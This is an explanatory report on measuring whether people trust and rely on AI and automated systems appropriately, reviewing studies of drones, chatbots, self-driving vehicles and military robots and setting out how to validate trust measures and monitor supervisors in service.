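The loss from relying too much or too little is the best possible score minus the best score at the person's level of reliance. The loss from failing to tell when the system is right is the best score at that level of reliance minus the person's actual score.

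Suppose a supervisor and a drone disagree about whether 100 landing spots are safe. The only useful clue to which of them is right is the quality of the camera image. In 30 cases the image is clear, and the supervisor is right in 18 of them. In the other 70 it is blurred, and the supervisor is right in only 2 and the drone in 68. The ideal strategy is to overrule the drone when the image is clear and follow it when the image is blurred, which gives 18 + 68 = 86 correct decisions.

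| Strategy | Follows the drone | Correct decisions | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Loss from amount of reliance | Loss from poor choice of occasions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use image quality | 70 | 86 | 85% | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Follow at random 70% of the time | 70 | 62 | 70% | 30% | 0 | 24 |
| Always follow | 100 | 80 | 100% | 0% | 6 | 0 |

Schemmer and colleagues' measures suggest that the supervisor who follows the drone at random underrelies on it when it is right and overrelies on it when it is wrong. The decision-theoretic measure shows instead that this supervisor relies on the drone exactly the right amount, so telling them to trust it more or less would not help, and they need to learn what a blurred image means.

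The supervisor who always follows the drone has a relative self-reliance of 0%, the worst possible, yet loses only six of a possible 86 correct decisions. If the image gave no clue, always following would be ideal, because the drone is right in 80 of the 100 disagreements. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that people should always follow a system that is better on average if its errors are random, and that a perfect score on both of their measures is probably unattainable in practice.

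The two approaches agree more closely when operators have clear clues to the system's errors and mistakes in both directions are equally serious. When one kind of mistake is more serious, the decision-theoretic score can weight each error by its severity, while Schemmer and colleagues' measures count every switch equally.

The decision-theoretic measure requires the analyst to know what information the operator had. If the analyst overlooked the image quality, the calculated best possible score would be 80 instead of 86, and the supervisor who used image quality would appear to exceed it. Schemmer and colleagues' measures don't require a model of the operator's information, so it makes sense to report them first and use the decision-theoretic losses to decide what to fix.

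### What researchers measure in practice

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review from April 2026, screened 729 search results and found 22 studies that objectively measured whether people relied on AI advice appropriately. Ten checked whether people's final decisions followed correct advice and rejected incorrect advice, and ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues. The other two classified each combination of first decision, advice and final decision by whether the system's influence was helpful or harmful.

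Accuracy was the most common measure, used in 16 studies, but it can't show whether mistakes came from too much reliance or too little. Thirteen studies measured overreliance, but only eight measured underreliance. A study that measures only overreliance wouldn't record the 40 good spots that operator C refused, so C could seem like a model supervisor.

Even "overreliance" can refer to different rates. The supervisor who followed the drone at random accepted its advice in 14 of the 20 cases where it was wrong, or 70%. The review's formula divides by all 100 cases of initial disagreement, which gives 14%.

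The participants were novices in 20 of the 22 studies, and many did tasks unrelated to anything they knew. Seven studies simulated the AI system instead of building one. Most tasks had a single right answer and lasted one session, so there is little evidence about how reliance develops over months, or about systems whose answers can be partly right. Wischnewski and colleagues found a similar gap in the older research, where none of the 96 papers reported a field study. A drone company can use the formulas with its own supervisors, but the supervisors' rates may differ from those in these experiments.

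### A testbed that compares trust and performance live

*CRIDIT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes CRiDiT, a system that compares trust with trustworthiness while people work. The results, reported in September 2026, cover 144 steps from 15 people who used a chatbot for tasks in hiring, finance or law, with five people in each field.

CRiDiT scores both the person's trust and the chatbot's trustworthiness from 0 to 1. The trust score depends mainly on whether the person accepts the chatbot's answers, and less on ratings. The trustworthiness score changes when an observer marks something in the exchange as good or bad and enters how serious it is. The researchers also inserted flaws and corrections without telling the participants. CRiDiT subtracts the trustworthiness score from the trust score and reports overtrust or undertrust if the gap exceeds a threshold of 0.06 to 0.08, depending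 on the field.

By this method, participants overtrusted the chatbot in 55 steps, undertrusted it in 48 and had calibrated trust in 41. These totals depend heavily on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.15, CRiDiT would have reported a mismatch in about half of the steps instead of 72%.

All 15 sessions began in undertrust because of how the two starting scores were measured, not because of the participants' experience of the chatbot. The trustworthiness score started at 0.925, the underlying model's result on a general-knowledge test called MMLU. The trust score came from a questionnaire with answers from 1 to 7, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Its average starting value was 0.658, equivalent to an answer of about 5. CRiDiT therefore classified sessions as undertrust by comparing a 5 out of 7 with a success rate of 92.5%. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established that the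 two scores are comparable.

The starting gap also affected later results. In one session, a flaw lowered the chatbot's score from 0.925 to 0.730 while the participant's trust stayed the same. Because the participant had seemed to undertrust the chatbot at the start, the flaw made their trust look better calibrated.

The researchers recorded 25 times when a flaw lowered the chatbot's score. The person's trust score did not change after 16 of them. People may often have failed to notice flaws, which would be worrying in legal or financial work. But the observer decided how much each flaw mattered, and participants may have noticed some and thought them unimportant. Checking whether participants could point out the flaws afterwards would help to distinguish these explanations.

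When CRiDiT reported overtrust, it also displayed a warning to verify the output carefully, but people's trust scores stayed the same in 21 of the 26 steps with only this warning. Correcting the chatbot's answer narrowed the gap between trust and performance in all six cases of overtrust. This is weak evidence about people's trust, because a correction automatically raised the chatbot's score. In three of the six cases, the person's trust also rose.

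Ding and colleagues propose starting the trustworthiness score from evidence about the task at hand, or reporting no mismatch until there is enough evidence. They also want to keep the evidence behind each score, because nobody can tell from a gap between two scores which one is wrong. A drone company, for example, could ask supervisors what percentage of gusty landings they expect to be safe, and report overtrust only once the drone has made enough gusty landings to check their answer.

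## Running the measures in trials and in service

Before a company acts on its trust measures, it should run a validation trial, an experiment that tests whether the measures change when people have reason to trust the system more or less. Suppose the drone company wants to use trust ratings, the time supervisors spend watching the camera feed, and their takeover rate. In the trial, supervisors would oversee a simulated drone while testers control how often its landings fail.

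### Varying the system's reliability

The testers should write down beforehand how they expect each measure to change. For example, if the drone's success rate drops from 98% to 80%, supervisors should rate it lower, watch it for longer and take over more often. Half of the supervisors should start with the better drone and half with the worse one, because first impressions can last.

*The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (Holland and Neyedli, 2025) shows why the order of good and poor performance matters. Eighty people judged whether images contained more orange or blue pixels, with advice from an automated assistant, and learned the right answer after each of 300 images. The assistant's accuracy rose in steps from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. People rated their trust every ten images. The ratings did not follow the assistant's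 accuracy in either group, but the group that started at 100% accuracy reported more trust throughout.

These ratings alone can't show whether trust stayed the same or the question failed to detect a change. People's task scores rose and fell with the assistant's accuracy, which Holland and Neyedli interpret as a sign of complacency. But anyone who accepts a fixed share of the advice will score higher when the advice improves, even if their trust never changes. The agreement rate would have been a better second measure.

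Testers also have to decide when to ask about trust. *Predictive robot eyes shape visual attention, performance, and trust*, a study of an industrial robot, measured trust before people used the robot and after each of three blocks, of which only the second contained an error. This schedule shows how much people trust the robot at first and how that trust grows, falls and recovers.

*Measuring Trust in a Simulated Human Agent Team Task* (Ficke, Addis and colleagues, 2023) describes a denser schedule for an hour-long search-and-rescue simulation. Participants complete an eight-item questionnaire before the task, halfway through and at the end, and answer a single question every ten minutes. Logs and body sensors record data throughout. A robot makes a serious mistake at about 10, 30 or 50 minutes, depending on the group. Because participants also answer questions at those times, testers should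 decide in advance whether the mistake or the questions come first.

The trial should also include at least two sessions on different days with the same success rate. If a supervisor's scores differ widely between them, the measure is too unstable to track one person's trust.

### Checking what the measures have in common

A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same thing. It has discriminant validity if it differs from measures of other things, such as workload.

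Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026), in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, counted a correlation above 0.30 with a related measure as evidence of convergence, and one above 0.90 as a sign that the new questionnaire was redundant. Correlations with unrelated measures had to be below 0.30. They left the questions about performance and frustration out of their workload questionnaire because they expected the answers to be related to trust.

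These limits are lenient. A measure that correlates at 0.31 with trust and 0.29 with workload would pass both tests but barely distinguish them. The drone company should therefore compare the two correlations for each measure. If watching time correlates at −0.5 with trust ratings and 0.2 with workload, it is a reasonable measure of trust. If the takeover rate correlates at −0.35 with trust and 0.6 with workload, it mostly reflects how busy supervisors are. Since the company wants to detect changes, it should calculate these correlations within each person over time as well as between people.

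Ficke and colleagues plan to use team effectiveness as the "unrelated" measure. But people have good reason to trust an effective team, so a correlation with team effectiveness would not count against a trust measure.

Experiments can give stronger evidence than correlations. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, people who used a more reliable adviser gave an average trust rating of 3.14, compared with 2.30 for a less reliable one. Reliability had no significant effect on workload. More transparent advice lowered workload without affecting trust. These results would be hard to explain if both ratings only reflected general satisfaction.

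### How many people a trial needs

The number of participants a trial needs depends on the smallest change in trust that would affect a decision. Suppose the drone company would retrain supervisors if a new landing routine lowered their trust by half a point out of 7. Each supervisor will try both routines, so the company calculates the number using the standard deviation of the changes in each supervisor's trust, which it can estimate from a similar experiment.

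Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, had people supervise a simulated self-driving car that began to follow the vehicle ahead too closely. Each of the 50 people in the analysis experienced this with and without a warning, in light and heavy traffic. In light traffic, average trust was 4.96 with a warning and 3.89 without one. The standard error of this difference was 0.18, which implies that individual changes had a standard deviation of

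s = 0.18 × √50 ≈ 1.27.

For an 80% chance of detecting an average change of δ at the usual 5% significance level, the company needs about

n = 7.85 × (s ÷ δ)² = 7.85 × (1.27 ÷ 0.5)² ≈ 51 people.

If each supervisor tried only one routine, the company would need about 92 in each group, or 184 in all, because ratings vary so much between people.

The company should recruit more than 51 people, since some sessions will fail. Correa-Jullian and colleagues had 72 volunteers but got valid data from only 50. At the same rate of loss, the company would have to recruit 74. Losses can also bias the result. In some of the invalid runs, the simulation malfunctioned when people handed control back to the car. People who hand control back may be more trusting than average, so excluding them could make trust look lower than it was.

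Checking convergent validity takes more people than detecting a change. With 51 people, the 95% interval for an observed correlation of 0.5 runs from 0.26 to 0.68. The company would need about 140 people for an 80% chance of showing that a true correlation of 0.5 is above 0.3.

### Soldiers with armed drones and robots

The US Department of Defense set up its Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation in 2023. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the Army's part of the work, which collected data from 114 soldiers at six events.

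| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | 13 | Planned two missions without robots, then with those expected by 2030 and 2040 |
| Drone demonstration | 10 | Handled and watched four drone systems |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Used a simulated armed drone and an armed four-legged robot |
| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Used new systems in mock combat over three weeks |
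| Engineering event | 23 | Used a four-legged robot and AI planning software in platoon exercises |
| Live-fire event | 24 | Dropped training rounds from a drone (18 soldiers) or trained with an armed robot (6) |

The researchers used the early events to help design the later ones. For example, the virtual environment included mistakes that soldiers and machines had made in the exercises. In the mock combat, soldiers answered trust questionnaires before and after training and after platoon- and company-level missions. Some soldiers also wore audio recorders and body cameras.

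Mezzacappa and colleagues considered existing questionnaires too general for weapons, so they wrote one that asked soldiers to compare the AI with a "battle buddy". The questions fell into four groups according to how soldiers answered them. Three concerned how well the machine followed the mission plan, how dangerous it was and how it compared with a soldier. The fourth contained positive questions about trust that counted in the wrong direction. They conclude that this version may not be a clear measure of trust, partly because some questions were confusing or asked two things at once.

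The analysis used data from 67 soldiers across three events. Kopka and colleagues report that researchers generally recommend at least 300 people for a related kind of analysis, so even the four groups are uncertain. Finding the confusing questions in a pilot study would have taken less effort than finding them in the field.

The live-fire event came closest to a validation trial, because the researchers divided soldiers into three groups whose drones performed with different levels of success. The event ended when all three drones had broken, and a malfunction prevented two of the six soldiers with the robot from completing a round of practice. Mezzacappa and colleagues were still analysing the data when they published and do not report whether trust followed performance. So far, the study is more useful as a guide to collecting data in realistic conditions than as evidence about soldiers'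 trust.

### Jaguar Land Rover's near misses

*Building Trust in Highly Automated and Autonomous Vehicles* (Proctor, 2023) reports the results of five trials that the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover ran between 2016 and 2018. People rode alone in a self-driving pod at no more than about 6 miles per hour and completed the Jian checklist after each trip.

| Trial | People | Trips | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
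| 1 | 20 | 8 | Trust rose steadily, on both the checklist and a single question |
| 2 | 6 | 24 over three days | Trust was still rising on the third day |
| 3 | 25 | 9, with a near miss on the fifth | Trust dropped sharply, then recovered within two trips |
| 4 | 25 | 9, with a near miss on the first | Trust took about seven trips to recover |
| 5 | 40 | 4 long or 8 short | Trust was higher with short trips |

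In the near miss, the pod drove towards what looked like a solid wall, stopped abruptly about 15 centimetres away and lost power. The wall was a fabric sheet with more space behind it, and testers had programmed the pod to stop there.

The second trial tested whether people could answer the checklist repeatedly, because its creators had told the team they had not designed it for that. Proctor found the steady rise in scores reassuring, but scores might also drift upwards just because people answer the same questions 24 times. The drop after the near miss is better evidence that scores still respond to events after several uses.

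Proctor suggests that early good trips led passengers to treat the later near miss as a glitch. This is plausible, but the two near-miss trials recruited their passengers separately, so differences between the two groups may explain part of the result. In the fifth trial, passengers who took eight short trips also had more breaks and answered the checklist twice as often as those who took four long ones, and either could have affected their ratings.

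The quick recovery in trust may also have been poorly calibrated. In the third trial, trust was higher after the seventh trip than just before the near miss. With a uniform prior, four good trips out of four give an estimated success rate of 5 ÷ 6 = 83%, and six out of seven give 7 ÷ 9 = 78%. Passengers therefore had slightly less reason to trust the pod than before the near miss, unless they counted the emergency stop as a success. The trials did not test whether changes in trust were justified.

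### Hands on the wheel

*Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation* (Petkac, Sato and colleagues, 2025) compared questionnaires with the position of drivers' hands. Twenty-five people sat in a simulated self-driving car through eight near misses, in which an experimenter in a linked simulator drove the other vehicle. The researchers told one group that the car had Level 2 automation, which the driver must supervise constantly, and the other that it had Level 3, where the driver only has to take over on request, although the car behaved identically for both.

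Petkac and colleagues scored hand position from 1 (both hands off the wheel) to 5 (a hand at the top), treating a higher score as a sign of lower trust. The Level 2 group averaged 3.60 and the Level 3 group 2.45, a significant difference (p = 0.007). Scores on two trust questionnaires did not differ significantly between the groups. The researchers conclude that behaviour may reflect aspects of trust that questionnaires miss.

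A simpler explanation is that the researchers had told the Level 2 group to keep their hands on the wheel. That instruction alone could produce the difference in hand position, whatever the drivers thought of the car. Each group also had about 12 people, so the questionnaires had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was very large, more than one standard deviation.

Hand position did not show convergent validity either. Its only significant correlation with the questionnaires was in the wrong direction, since drivers in the Level 3 group who reported less distrust held their hands higher. To test the measure fairly, researchers would give all drivers the same instructions about their hands and vary how well the car drives.

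### A timetable for service

Once a measure has passed a trial, the company can use it during ordinary work. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends monitoring systems continuously after release, using logs, telemetry and user feedback, and adding regular tests in realistic scenarios. The company can take readings continuously if they require no effort from operators, but it should use questions and probes only in a sample of cases because they take time.

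For 12 supervisors who each oversee about 20 landings a shift and 400 a month, the timetable might look like this:

| When | What the company collects | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Every landing | Near misses, rule violations, takeovers, camera checks, wind, software version | The duty manager stops flights in the affected conditions after a serious violation |
| Every shift | One trust rating, after a randomly chosen landing | The analyst updates the trust estimate |
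| Every week | Each supervisor's checks and takeovers, compared with their own baseline in similar wind | The analyst asks an extra question if a reading is unusual |
| Every month | The number of safe landings each supervisor expects in the next 100, in calm air and in gusts; about eight planted errors | The training manager compares expectations with the record |
| Every three months | A full trust questionnaire; scenario tests in a simulator | The safety engineer reviews the limits for safe flight |
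| After a major update | New baselines for the drone and the supervisors | The safety engineer decides when normal limits apply again |

An extra question makes sense when a supervisor's behaviour changes sharply, when two measures conflict, or when the trust estimate has become too uncertain to use. A planted error is useful when the answer doesn't resolve the uncertainty, for example if a supervisor stops checking the feed and rates their trust at 95 out of 100.

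### Who acts on an alarm

Limits that are too tight will produce more alarms than anyone can investigate. Four measures for 12 supervisors, checked weekly, give 2,496 comparisons a year. If the company flags every reading more than two standard deviations from a supervisor's baseline, it can expect about 114 false alarms a year by chance. A limit of three standard deviations would give about seven but would miss smaller changes. A sensible compromise is to ask a question at two standard deviations and arrange a conversation at three, or when an unusual reading persists.

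Alarms about the drone need different limits. One descent towards a person is enough to stop flights, even if the monthly average looks normal. The guidebook advises testers to document, before deployment, the risk they will tolerate and the acceptable range of behaviour. This prevents a manager from moving the limit when an alarm is inconvenient.

Each alarm should go to a named person with the authority to act, or to a deputy on other shifts. The duty manager must be able to stop flights without asking whoever is responsible for delivery targets. If nobody responds within a set time, flights in the affected conditions should stop automatically. An alarm about a supervisor's trust should go to the training manager, who should first check whether the supervisor has noticed a real problem with the drone.

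### When an update calls for a new baseline

The company needs new baselines when an update changes how the drone flies or what supervisors see. A new screen layout, for example, requires new baselines for the supervisors but not for the drone, and a correction to delivery receipts requires none. In less obvious cases, engineers can run both versions on recorded landings and keep the old baseline if the two make practically the same choices.

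A reliable baseline takes time. If a supervisor checks 30% of landings, the 95% interval around that rate is about 9 percentage points either way after 100 landings and 4.5 after 400. Until the baseline is reliable, the company can rely more on direct questions.

Supervisors may not adjust their trust after the update. In Holland and Neyedli's experiment, people's first experience of the assistant mattered more than later changes in its accuracy. A supervisor who learned on a dependable version might keep trusting a worse one. The company should therefore tell supervisors what has changed and ask again how many safe landings they expect, rather than assume they will notice a difference themselves.

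### How service data go wrong

Average trust can rise because the people who distrust the system leave. Suppose six supervisors rate their trust at 80 and six at 40, for an average of 60. Four of those who gave a 40 resign or move to other work, and everyone who stays loses 5 points of trust. The average is now (6 × 75 + 2 × 35) ÷ 8 = 65, which is 5 points higher even though every remaining supervisor trusts the drone less. Comparing only the people who gave ratings in both periods shows the fall. The company should also report how many left and ask them why, since they may know about failures that the log missed.

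Supervisors may watch a new drone closely out of curiosity, then check it less often as it becomes familiar. Trust ratings can also drift for a long time, as they did over 24 trips in Proctor's second trial. A company that measured its baseline in the first week might credit a later update with a rise in trust that would have happened anyway. Introducing the update at a random half of the depots, and at the rest a month later, would help to separate its effect from this drift.

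People also change their behaviour when a measure affects their pay. Suppose supervisors take over on 10% of gusty landings, and 2% of those landings include a near miss. The company then starts paying a bonus for fewer takeovers, and the takeover rate falls to 5% while near misses rise to 4%. Supervisors may be letting the drone make mistakes they would previously have prevented, even though the lower takeover rate makes them seem to trust it more. A bonus for catching planted errors could also encourage supervisors to reject good landing spots.

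The simplest protection is to keep trust measures out of pay and performance reviews. The company can also repeat, every year, the checks from the validation trial. If the takeover rate correlated with trust ratings at −0.5 in the trial but correlates at only −0.1 now, it no longer measures what it did, and the company should stop using it as a sign of trust.

### Monitoring staff

Volunteers in a trial can refuse or leave. The drivers in Petkac and colleagues' study gave written consent, and a university review board had approved the study. Jaguar Land Rover's research ethics committee approved the pod trials, in which passengers learned only afterwards that the near miss was staged. An employee who depends on the company for a living is less free to refuse, so a signed form is weaker evidence that they consented freely.

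According to the Department of Defense guidebook, organizations must address the privacy and security concerns of collecting data from systems in service. Rules on monitoring employees differ between countries, so the company should check them for each depot before it starts recording. It can also choose to collect less than the rules allow. Takeover records are part of running the drone safely. Gaze tracking and heart sensors are much harder to justify outside a trial, so these measures should be voluntary, as probes are.

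Recordings also capture more than is needed to measure trust. A recorder on a soldier's uniform can pick up the conversations of people nearby, and a camera below a supervisor's screen may film colleagues. If the company wants only the time spent watching the feed, its software can calculate this during the shift and delete the video. The company should also tell supervisors how long it keeps their results and let them correct mistakes, such as a takeover recorded under the wrong person's name.

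Voluntary measures such as gaze tracking miss the supervisors who refuse them, and those supervisors may also be the ones who trust the drone or the company least. The company can report the refusal rate and compare the average takeover rates of supervisors who refuse and those who agree. It should not treat a refusal as distrust of the drone, because the supervisor may object only to the camera.
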